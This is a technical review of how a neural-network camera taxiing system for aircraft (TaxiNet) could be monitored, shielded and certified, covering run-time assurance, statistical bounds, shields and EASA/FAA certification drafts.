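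*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies conformal prediction to taxiing in X-Plane. It allows errors of up to 1.3 m and 7 degrees, and requires the aircraft to stay within 6 m of the centerline. With the steering law of Katz and colleagues, constant errors this large in the same direction would put the aircraft about 5.5 m off the line. The study uses a different controller, but the calculation suggests that such errors leave little margin within the 6 m limit and are far too large for Boeing's 1.5 m requirement.

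In these simulations, the camera images deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds. An anomaly detector checks for unfamiliar images, and in one test more than 80% of the runs would have failed without the system's intervention. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* also uses conformal prediction during operation, to decide which steering commands are safe.

All these bounds hold on average over runs like those sampled. Suppose 10% of the sampled runs took place at night, and the bounds hold in 95% of all runs. The 5% that exceed the bounds could all be night runs, so an aircraft that taxis only at night might exceed them half the time.

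## Can the aircraft be kept safe when the network is wrong?

Engineers who use run-time assurance assume that the network will sometimes be wrong. The network steers the aircraft while a monitor, built from simpler components that can be verified with established methods, watches it. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch passes control to a fallback controller or stops the aircraft. The safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, rather than on the network.

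ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions, covers this arrangement. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), who include Boeing and US Federal Aviation Administration employees, discuss its second revision. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) explains that this scheme treats the network's output as untrusted even when its inputs are sound. The monitor is conventional software with its own certification.

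Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists four things a monitor can check:

- the network's input, such as an image of a kind on which it performs badly
- its internal state, as the guard based on Prophecy's neuron rules does
- its output, as the monitor based on the weakest assumption does
- the aircraft itself, for example its position on the runway

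Cofer also points out that the monitors and the fallback have to be easier to verify than the network. If a monitor is a large neural network, the engineers have two components they can't verify instead of one.

### The 2020 taxiing demonstration

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system for taxiing with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. It had to keep the aircraft on the pavement and also avoid stopping it on the runway unnecessarily. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

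| Monitor | How it estimates the offset | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up movements from the GPS velocity signal | first choice |
| Computer vision | finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection | when GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate | when both others are unavailable |

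The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. If the GPS velocity is wrong by a constant 0.05 m/s, the estimated offset is wrong by 3 m after a minute. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 m/s², the inertial estimate is wrong by 18 m over the same time.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It does not measure the aircraft's position, so the system uses it only to decide when normal taxiing can resume after an intervention.

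A selector chooses the most reliable position estimate. A contingency manager then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command based on the aircraft's present position and predicted stopping point. Suppose the aircraft points 10 degrees away from the line and its brakes decelerate it at 1 m/s². From 5 m/s, it needs 12.5 m to stop and drifts another 2.2 m sideways. From 2.5 m/s, it needs 3.1 m and drifts 0.5 m. SLOW therefore reduces the risk without stopping the aircraft, and gives the network time to recover.

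The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness. They also used the AGREE tool to check that the components' assumptions and guarantees are compatible. These proofs cover the decision logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates it receives.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and had to taxi at 4 pm, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe, but he doesn't say how many runs there were or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the work as a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safe operation. The demonstration shows that the parts of the system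 work together when the network is badly wrong, which is probably when an error is easiest to detect.

According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, and the videos show a network with a simulated defect. Neither the page nor Cofer's slides mention a trial on a real aircraft.

One reason to use conventional instruments to check the network rather than to steer the aircraft is that a monitor can be less accurate than a steering system. Suppose the vision monitor can be wrong by up to 2 m. With the braking distances above, the system can still keep the aircraft within 10 m of the centerline by halting it when the monitor reads about 5.8 m. But it couldn't enforce Boeing's 1.5 m limit, because the aircraft may be 2 m off the centerline when the monitor reads zero. The network would still have to steer precisely,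 and the monitor would only keep the aircraft from leaving the runway.

### Learning the safe boundary by experiment

Designing a monitor requires knowing which offsets, headings and conditions are dangerous. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes how one program, SYSAI, identifies them and another, R2U2, uses the results to check the aircraft while it taxis.

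SYSAI learns the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions in a loop:

1. Fit a statistical model to the runs simulated so far. The model is a collection of decision trees, each of which divides the conditions into regions and fits a simple formula to each region.
2. Find the conditions where another run would be most informative, especially near the predicted boundary.
3. Simulate a run under those conditions, add the result and repeat.

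He and Schumann report that each run takes about three minutes because X-Plane has to simulate the whole taxi in real time. A thousand runs would take 50 hours, so choosing them well saves a lot of time.

In one experiment, the team varied the starting offset and heading at 9 am in clear conditions. They counted a run as successful if the offset stayed within a limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (9.1 m), about half did with 40 feet (12.2 m), and all did with 50 feet (15.2 m). Aircraft that started left of the centerline did better than those that started right of it, and other groups found the same with other networks.

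The team then varied the time of day with the 40-foot limit. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow was in view. Fremont and colleagues had identified the same two causes.

A 40-foot (12 m) limit would be useless on the runway that Katz and colleagues modelled, where the edge is 10 m from the centerline. SYSAI can find the boundary for any limit, but someone still has to choose the right limit. The boundary is also a statistical estimate from simulated runs, so using it in a monitor does not prove that the conditions inside the boundary are safe.

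R2U2 then checks rules in temporal logic, like those in the tests by Fremont and colleagues. The examples that Yuning He and colleagues give include:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The heading estimate may be outside ±10 degrees only for less than 2 seconds | tolerate brief errors |
| No more than three such brief errors in 20 seconds | notice when they become frequent |
| Speed between 0 and 5 m/s while taxiing | prevent speeding and rolling backward |
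| 90% of the runway covered within 4 to 5 minutes | notice poor progress |

R2U2 can also analyse the frequencies in a signal to detect an aircraft swinging from side to side.

Another rule should raise an alarm when a large heading error lasts for about 10 seconds:

□ ((|HE| > 10°) U[0,9] (|HE| ≤ 8°))

U means "until", so the error may stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 degrees or less, which must happen within nine seconds. But as written, the rule also fails whenever the error is between 8 and 10 degrees, because neither condition is true then, so an aircraft with a heading error of 9 degrees would trigger the alarm at once. The intended rule was probably that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 degrees or less within nine seconds.

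Even the corrected rule would be slow to respond. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees moves 8.7 m sideways in ten seconds. If it started on the centerline, it would nearly reach the edge of a runway that extends 10 m to either side.

These heading rules use the network's own estimates, so they can miss a consistent error. R2U2 can look for a bias by adding up a signal over time, but this would not reveal a constant error in the estimated offset, because the controller steers the aircraft to bring that estimate to zero. Yuning He and colleagues say a more realistic study would include GPS and runway maps, and the 2024 version does use signals from the navigation system.

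### Dirt on the lens and a second network

SYSAI also helps distinguish harmless camera faults from dangerous ones. The team placed a black square in the camera image to represent dirt or an insect. In many positions the square hardly affected taxiing, but it was dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network probably detects the centerline.

The resulting monitor uses a conventional program to locate the obstruction and compares its location with SYSAI's map of dangerous regions. It then calculates a risk score and checks whether the problem persists. Darkness should not trigger the monitor. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would stop the aircraft much more often. The team doesn't report how many obstructions the monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises.

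If a check fails, the switch can activate a simple fallback such as dead reckoning, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. He and Schumann add a second network as another option. One network had a small bias at negative offsets, while the other was better there but made large errors at large positive offsets. R2U2 can switch to whichever network is more reliable in the current situation, according to SYSAI's analysis, and uses the fallback only if neither is good enough. The switch can phase in the change to avoid a sudden movement, and rules prevent it from switching back and forth repeatedly.

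The monitor needs to know the offset to choose between networks. If it takes the offset from the active network, a wrong estimate could make it choose the wrong network. The second network depends on the same camera, so a shadow could mislead both. When the monitor finds that a network is performing safely, He and Schumann call the finding an "assured result". The term seems too strong, because the finding rests on a statistical model of simulated runs.

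### Unfamiliar images and dangerous ones

Cofer's confidence monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous, since a network trained in clear weather may work well under clouds it has not seen before. But an image can look familiar and still cause a failure, as in Chakraborty and Bansal's study, where a painted marking led the aircraft off the runway in what looked like an ordinary daylight view.

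Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained their detector on images from states where the closed loop fails. It can react to a familiar-looking image that leads to failure, but it can only learn from failures that the search has found. A designer could use this detector for known problems and an anomaly detector, like the one in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, for untested conditions.

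The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested on Boeing's 24-layer network rejected only 34% of the images whose heading class the network got wrong. It also rejected 11% of those it got right (840 of 7,775), although some of these may not have been false alarms, because the network may have got the offset wrong.

Even a much better detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of dangerous images and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 images it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. That share falls further as the network's errors become rarer.

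### Blocking unsafe commands with a shield

A shield permits only commands that are safe in every state that is still possible given the estimate. It does not check whether the estimate is wrong. The two shields designed for taxiing use a simplified model with five classes of offset, three classes of heading and three commands (left, straight and right).

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* first builds a shield for a system that always knows its true state. A program calculates σ(s, a) for each state s and command a. This is the probability of failure within the next few steps if the aircraft carries out command a and then makes the best possible choices. The shield permits the command if σ(s, a) is at most a chosen limit λ.

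Conformal prediction then turns the network's single answer into a set C of possible states, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. The final shield permits only the commands that pass for the whole set:

A(C) = all commands a for which σ(s, a) ≤ λ for every state s in C

For example, suppose C contains two states: centered and pointing straight, and at the right edge and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe in both. If C also contains the state at the left edge and pointing left, no command is safe in all three. The run is then stuck, and something outside the shield has to stop the aircraft or call a person.

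The experiments used a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, instead of an aircraft. The team collected 5,500 images, set aside 15% of them to calibrate the sets, and used PRISM to calculate the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, the robot failed less often, but the sets grew so large that it usually got stuck and completed fewer runs.

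The study proves a guarantee only for perfect perception. If the system knows its state and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the experiments, this limit is 96% after 30 steps, which is almost no guarantee. To bring it down to 5%, λ would have to be about 0.0017.

When perception is imperfect, the shield undermines the statistics, because blocking some commands changes which states the aircraft visits and therefore which images its camera captures. The team suggests collecting new calibration images with the shield switched on, rebuilding the sets and repeating the process. They leave proving that this works to future research.

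### Using the history of estimates

Scarbro and Mangal, who also worked on the conformal shield, later built a shield that uses earlier estimates and commands as well as the latest image. An aircraft that was centered a moment ago is unlikely to be at the edge now, so the history can rule out states that the latest image alone cannot.

The model is an interval partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means the controller receives estimates of the state but never the true state. "Interval" means the probability of each misreading is known only to within a range, which the team calculates from labelled images. The taxiing model has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 possible readings, so there are 256 ranges. To have 95% confidence that all of them are correct, the team can allow each only about a 0.0002 probability of being wrong, so the ranges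 have to be fairly wide.

At each step, the shield updates the probability of every state. It applies the known effect of the last command, weights each state's probability by how likely that state was to produce the new reading, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because the misreading rates are ranges, the updated probabilities are ranges too.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states. The first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 before the new reading. The reading has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in the first state and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the second. The new probability of the first state is lowest when everything counts against it:

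0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The opposite choices give the highest value, 0.87. If a command is safe only in the first state, the shield can guarantee only a 54% chance of safety, so it permits the command at a threshold β of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with time, so following each one exactly would soon take too long. The shield instead uses linear programming to calculate only the lowest and highest probability of each state. This is an over-approximation, so the shield may block a safe command but never permits one that fails the test.

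In the taxiing model, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least βᴴ, provided the ranges contain the true misreading rates. With β = 0.95, the highest value tested, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a 20-step taxiing run is 36%. Raising it to 95% for the same 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997.

The measured results are better than that, but still poor. Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs for each setting and chose, for every shield, the threshold with the fewest failures:

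| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges, with history | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Ranges approximated by sampling, with history | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Single misreading rates, with history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Single misreading rates, latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

With 200 runs, each percentage near 30% is uncertain by about 6 points, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The 10-point gain over single misreading rates is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. When a search program picked the most harmful misreading rates within the ranges, the first shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%.

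An earlier type of shield, which checks only whether a state is possible and not how probable it is, blocked almost every taxiing run from the start. This happened because the network makes so many kinds of mistakes that such a shield can almost never rule out dangerous states.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their interval shield with the conformal shield, using the earlier study's robot data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so 2% finished. The interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%.

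Both results look worse next to an aircraft that never moves, which has no failures but gets "stuck" every time. Per 100 runs, the interval shield avoids 54 stops but has 32 failures, and the conformal shield avoids 14.5 stops but has 12.5 failures. Anyone who considers leaving the taxiway more than 1.7 times as bad as stopping would do better not to taxi than to use either shield. Like the 2023 probability model, this one is too coarse to predict how a real aircraft would perform, but the rates suggest that a shield can't make up for a network that errs this often.

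The ranges don't cover a change in conditions either. Watson and colleagues found that Boeing's network is much less accurate in the dark. Ranges calculated from bright and dark images together would therefore probably fit neither condition, and the guarantee would not cover an aircraft taxiing at night.

### Steering for the worst case

*GUARDIAN* replaces an unsafe steering command instead of blocking it. It protects TinyTaxiNet against small disturbances to the pixels, up to a limit ε that the designer sets in advance.

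For each image, a solver calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any disturbance within the limit could have produced. The program then widens this range by the network's largest normal error to get a box that contains the true state.

*GUARDIAN* also uses a value V for each state, calculated in advance. V is zero or more if the right steering can keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the permitted disturbances to its motion. For a steering command u, the program calculates

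Φ(u) = the lowest V at the next step, over all states in the box and all permitted disturbances

If Φ(u) is zero or more, the program leaves the command alone. Otherwise it uses the command with the highest Φ.

An aircraft that starts in a safe state is guaranteed to stay in one, even when no command is safe for every state in the box. Suppose the box lies near the left edge and includes some states from which no command can keep the aircraft safe. A full right turn is still the best command for every state in the box. The aircraft's true state is one from which it can still be kept safe, so turning fully right keeps it safe.

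This works only if the same steering direction is right for every endangered state in the box. The proof therefore assumes that the safe direction is the same throughout such a region near an edge, and that the box is small enough to fit inside it. The guarantee would not apply if the image were so ambiguous that the aircraft might be close to either edge. The first assumption can be checked in advance, but the second has to be checked during taxiing.

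The researchers tested the method in X-Plane with ten images per second. The protected aircraft stayed on the runway under the same kind of attack (ε = 0.021) that had steered the unprotected one off it. For about 3 m, the box extended beyond the runway edge, and the program responded with the sharpest possible right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths that fitted the bounds at each step, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between images.

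Julian and colleagues had found no failure of TinyTaxiNet with disturbances of up to 0.027. A limit found by searching applies only to the system that was searched, and theirs used a different steering law and fewer images per second, so the results don't contradict each other.

The guarantee also depends on the figure for the network's largest normal error, which the study proposes to measure after training. No sample can rule out a larger error, which is also a problem for perception contracts. If a painted marking shifted the estimate by more than this figure, the true state would be outside the box, and the program could steer the aircraft in the wrong direction.

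### When GPS fails or the runway is busy

Cofer's system depends least on the camera of those described here, because two of its monitors measure movement in other ways. The conformal shield and *GUARDIAN* use the same image as the network. The interval shield also uses past estimates and commands, but those estimates come from the same camera.

Sharing a camera matters because a monitor works best when it and the network fail for different reasons. Suppose the network would take the aircraft off the runway in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such failure in 100. If the monitor's failures are independent of the network's, the aircraft leaves the runway in one run in 100,000. But if a tenth of the network's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, the rate rises to about one in 9,000.

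The GPS monitor is independent of the network, but Boeing wants to taxi by camera partly because GPS signals can fail. When they do, Cofer's system loses its preferred monitor at the time the aircraft most needs the network. The inertial monitor is reliable only for a short time, so after that only the conventional vision algorithm can check the network. That algorithm works differently from the network but also needs a visible centerline, and Fremont and colleagues found that the line is unclear where the two runways cross.

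False alarms are a practical problem as well. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of images, one image arrives per second, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in five minutes of taxiing is then 95%. Requiring two rejections in a row lowers the chance to about 3%, but the aircraft travels another 5 m before it reacts. As with the repeated readings of Boeing's guard, this helps less when the cause of the error persists from one image to the next.

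A false alarm does little harm if a pilot can take over, as in the "auto taxi" function that Boeing described in 2025. Without a pilot, the usual fallback is to stop, which keeps the aircraft on the pavement but may block a runway that another aircraft needs for landing. A slow taxi to the nearest exit would often be safer, but the fallback would then need a reliable position estimate of its own.

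## What does the case show about certification?

Regulators approve conventional airborne software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A trained network like TaxiNet can't be fully traced this way, and as of late 2026 the rules meant to address this are still mostly drafts.

### How conventional software earns approval

Approval starts with assessing the consequences of a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists five classes of failure for large aircraft: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no safety effect. The level determines how much evidence a developer has to produce under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software.

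Hand-written code such as TaxiNet's steering law fits this scheme well. Suppose the aircraft has to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. An engineer derives a more detailed requirement, that the controller must output φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ once per second, and a programmer writes one line of code for it. A test supplies an offset of 5 m and a heading of zero, and checks that the output is −3.7 degrees. A reviewer can trace the aircraft's requirement to the line of code and back, and can easily spot a line that serves no requirement.

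The standard also sets how much of the code the tests must exercise. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they also have to make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, the developer has to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

These measures reveal almost nothing about a neural network. A single image runs nearly every statement in TinyTaxiNet, because the network does the same sums on every input. Its only decisions are its 32 ReLUs, and a handful of images may be enough to switch each of them both on and off. Such a test would try only a handful of the more than four billion possible on-off combinations.

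### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The FAA attributes the problem to training, rather than a designer, producing the network. The designer can't derive detailed requirements for it or check them against the higher-level ones. An engineer can still require TaxiNet's offset estimate to be within 1 m of the true value. But a more detailed requirement would have to state which patterns of pixels show a centerline 2 m to the left, in sun, in rain and in the gap between two dashes. Nobody knows how to write that requirement, so the training images take its place.

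Using a small network doesn't solve this. TinyTaxiNet's adjustable numbers would fit on a few pages, but a reviewer who read them would find none that corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs the network is ordinary software, and engineers can show that the aircraft's computer uses the numbers produced by training, but this doesn't prove that they trained the network well.

Failure analysis has a similar gap. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects. But in tests by Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft's shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors even though no part had failed. The FAA warns that engineers may not even be able to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour in advance.

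There is no accepted way to show that a neural network complies with US aviation regulations. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The regulations themselves are less of a problem. They require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for networks that stop changing before they enter service.

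### The rules in late 2026

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, classifies systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a system that only gives advice can still be critical.

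| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | guidance, March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2; for now, no machine learning at assurance levels A and B |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft of 3 June 2026, open for comment until 12 August | adds Level 3 and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications, 10 November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning |
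| FAA Roadmap, Version I | plan, July 2024 | less critical systems first; networks that stop learning before use |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft, due on 31 December 2026 | crewed and uncrewed aircraft; supervised learning before use; up to assurance level C |

EASA describes Issue 02 of its Concept Paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, though it can already refer to them in a certification project. Binding rules are still to come. NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), a second proposal in 2026 is to add that framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal and the new Concept Paper among its recent work, but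 not the second proposal.

Level 3 is at an even earlier stage. EASA (2026) says that Proposed Issue 03 "explores" operations in which the human is remote or absent.

The joint standard has been delayed. The drafting committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European standards body's page for the committee, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with worked use cases to follow by mid-2027.

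In the United States, companies currently agree on criteria with the FAA one project at a time. The agency planned to generalise from these projects in position papers starting in early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. It thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

TaxiNet is technically the sort of system these documents cover first, because it learns from labelled images and its training ends before the aircraft moves. A developer could use the joint standard only if a failure would be no worse than "major", the severity that corresponds to level C. The severity depends on the airport as well as the aircraft. Rolling slowly onto the grass may only damage a wheel, but drifting into the path of a landing aircraft could kill people.

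### What the TaxiNet results would count for

A developer could submit some existing research to EASA under each of the main technical headings. Yuning He and Johann Schumann already relate their analysis of centerline tracking to EASA's objectives.

| What regulators ask for | What the TaxiNet research offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain: the conditions in which the system may work | simulation failures that show where the domain should end; failure probabilities for bright and dark images | limits tested with real cameras, at other airports and at higher speeds |
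| Representative data | a recall measure of how well an image generator covers its training images | evidence that simulated images represent real ones |
| Generalisation: performance on new images from the same domain | perception contracts checked on new images; statistical intervals for misreadings | bounds that hold when the mix of conditions changes |
| Robustness: stable performance despite disturbances | network proofs for small pixel changes; surrogate proofs for all the images a generator can draw | proofs that cover shadows, worn paint and unexpected markings |
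| Run-time monitoring | guards, shields and position monitors | low rates of missed and false alarms; independence from the camera |

Fremont and colleagues' Scenic program is close to an operational design domain, because it specifies the permitted times, clouds, rain and starting positions. It also gives the probability of each, so a developer could check whether the training data match the domain. But matching data may not be the best for training, since their most successful network learned from images that deliberately over-represented the runway intersection. A developer might therefore train on one mix of images and test on another, and would have to justify both.

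A domain can also make a weak system look better than it is. Yuning He and colleagues found satisfactory results only between about 9 am and 1 pm, with a loose limit on the offset. The developer could retrain the network or restrict taxiing to those hours. Restricting the hours is legitimate and probably safer than relying on retraining to work, but aircraft that land at other times would need another way to leave the runway.

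Perception contracts offer more than the table suggests, because they restore part of the broken chain. They turn the 1.5 m requirement into a testable limit on the network's errors, so the limit comes from the aircraft's safety rather than a general wish for accuracy. The chain still stops at the network, since nothing connects the contract to individual weights.

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. One way to calculate this limit uses the network's size, but for large networks the result can be too high to be useful. The simplest formulas grow with √(n/N), as the guarantee for inverse perception contracts does. The MobileNet version of TaxiNet has about 2.4 million adjustable numbers (n) and 40,000 training images (N), so the square root is about 7.7. A limit of 770% on an error rate is useless, so a developer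 would have to rely mainly on held-out test images.

Of the types of evidence, probabilities fit the old system least well. Under DO-178C, software has no failure rate, because the developer is expected to remove the errors. The committee behind the joint standard still treats a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, but it also treats safety as meeting set performance thresholds, with some error accepted. A network that misreads a few images could therefore count as correct. For TaxiNet, the threshold would have to cover whole runs as well as single images, because a lasting error is far more dangerous than a brief one.

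### Arguing the case as a whole

No single row of the table is enough to show that an aircraft is safe, so a developer also needs an argument that connects the evidence. An assurance case is a written argument of this kind. It starts with a claim, such as "the aircraft stays on the pavement under the stated conditions", and divides it into smaller claims until test results, proofs or analyses support each one. It also records the assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge one step without rejecting the rest.

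Asaadi, Denney and Pai built part of such a case for an unmanned aircraft's taxiing system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* and the related study of the system's components. They divide the claim that the system is dependable into measurable properties and give each an assurance measure, which is the probability that the system has that property. At the lowest level is the network's error in the estimated offset. They model this error with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts both the error and the uncertainty about it. The predictions are less certain where there are few test data.

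A simplified calculation shows how such a measure behaves. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is exactly on the centerline, and the requirement is to be within 1.5 m of it. The errors follow a bell curve around zero, whose standard deviation depends on the light:

| Light | Standard deviation of the error | Confidence that the aircraft is within 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 m | 99.7% |
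| Poor | 1.2 m | 79% |

Both cases have the same estimate but different levels of confidence. Asaadi, Denney and Pai therefore propose to keep calculating the measure while the aircraft moves, and to use it for decisions such as whether to continue. They call the result a dynamic assurance case because part of the argument is updated during operation rather than fixed at approval.

The confidence figure depends on the accuracy of the error model behind it. If the test data contain no afternoon shadows, the confidence may stay at 99.7% while a shadow pushes the estimate off by 3 m. The figure also applies to only one property and does not include the chance that the argument has left out a hazard altogether, which a regulator should probably worry about more.

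The FAA and NASA are exploring arguments built around three "overarching properties". Intent means the developers have described the right behaviour, and correctness means the system behaves as described. Innocuity means anything the system does beyond the description causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA regards innocuity as the hardest to show for AI. TaxiNet is a clear example, because the network followed a painted marking at the side of the runway although nobody had specified that behaviour.

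### Landing by camera

The closest comparable system with published certification work is a landing aid by the Swiss company Daedalean, which tested it in flight in a study with the FAA. A neural network finds the runway in the camera image, further calculations turn the runway's position into guidance, and a display shows the guidance to the pilot. EASA uses the study as a worked example in its Concept Paper.

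Daedalean and EASA had earlier developed the W-shaped process, which adapts the usual V-shaped diagram of systems engineering. In the V, requirements go down one side and tests come up the other. The W adds a second dip in the middle for the data, the training and the checking of the trained model. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that the partners had by then investigated every step. EASA describes how the landing study carries out the main ones:

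1. **Data:** independent groups produce the training and test images. No one labels the test images until the test phase, so the developers can't tune the network to them.
2. **Training:** the developers train the network repeatedly on different parts of the data, to check that no small part determines the result.
3. **Verification of the model:** requirements limit the distribution of errors over sequences of images. The tests include runways that the network has not seen.
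4. **Implementation:** the developers check the final version again on the computer that will run it.

The last step is incomplete. The flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware for lack of time, and EASA notes that a real product would have to follow the full process.

The evidence of robustness is also thin. It consists partly of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network, and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the calculated position. A saliency map can show that a network relies on the wrong object, but it does not limit the error. The explanations that Wu, Wu and Barrett computed for their small taxiing network at least come with a guarantee. EASA nevertheless treats the learning and explanation objectives as fully achievable in this example and therefore adds no separate layer of protection, which seems optimistic.

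Even so, the landing aid displays the runway corners it has found, so a pilot can see whether they are in the right place. If they are, the guidance will be accurate. TaxiNet returns two numbers and marks nothing in the image to check them against. A version that marked the centerline in the image and calculated the offset from its position would be easier for a pilot or a conventional monitor to check.

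Airbus has put more emphasis on test flights. It ended its ATTOL project in 2020 after more than 500 of them, and announced that an airliner had taxied, taken off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. About 450 of the flights collected video, and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings went perfectly, Airbus could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one landing in ten fails. Such flights can show that the idea works on a real aircraft, which simulations of TaxiNet can't, but they are far too few to demonstrate the reliability that passengers expect.

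Besides Airbus's robustness study of a runway object classifier, a consortium that includes Airbus Protect carried out a two-year research project for EASA on approving machine learning. The project aimed to find concrete ways of meeting the agency's learning objectives, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It dealt with representative data, generalisation and robustness, the three areas in which the TaxiNet results are incomplete.

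### With and without a pilot

Boeing's newer auto-taxi system, another worked example in the Concept Paper, depends on a crew. Boeing and EASA use it in a joint project to test future requirements. The system receives a clearance by radio, plans a route, steers the aircraft and detects obstacles with a laser scanner. EASA doesn't say it is the same system as TaxiNet. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated it at NASA Ames on a Cessna Caravan, the aircraft type in most TaxiNet simulations.

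The pilot who would normally steer instead watches the system and can take over at any time. The crew also decides whether the weather and light are suitable. This puts the system at Level 2 and makes a person, rather than the software, responsible for detecting when the aircraft has left its operational design domain, which is a difficult technical problem.

A crew is a good defence against sudden, obvious errors, but slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose an aircraft is on the centerline, using the steering law of Katz and colleagues, and the network begins to estimate its position as 3 m too far to the right. The nose turns by less than 4 degrees, and the aircraft moves sideways at about 0.3 m/s at most. It passes Boeing's 1.5 m limit in less than six seconds, without a noticeable jolt.

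The instruments could also mislead the crew. A display of the network's own estimate would first read 3 m to the right and then fall steadily to zero, so the aircraft would seem to be returning to the line while it was moving away. Only the view outside or an independent sensor would reveal the error, and the view outside is worst in the dark, when Boeing's network also errs most. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

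At higher speeds, a pilot has less time to correct an error. Most TaxiNet results are for 5 m/s, just under 10 knots. The Concept Paper's example limits speed to 10 knots in turns but allows 30 knots elsewhere. At 30 knots, a heading error of 4 degrees moves the aircraft sideways by more than a metre every second. If the pilot needs three seconds to notice and react, the aircraft will have moved over 3 m sideways by then.

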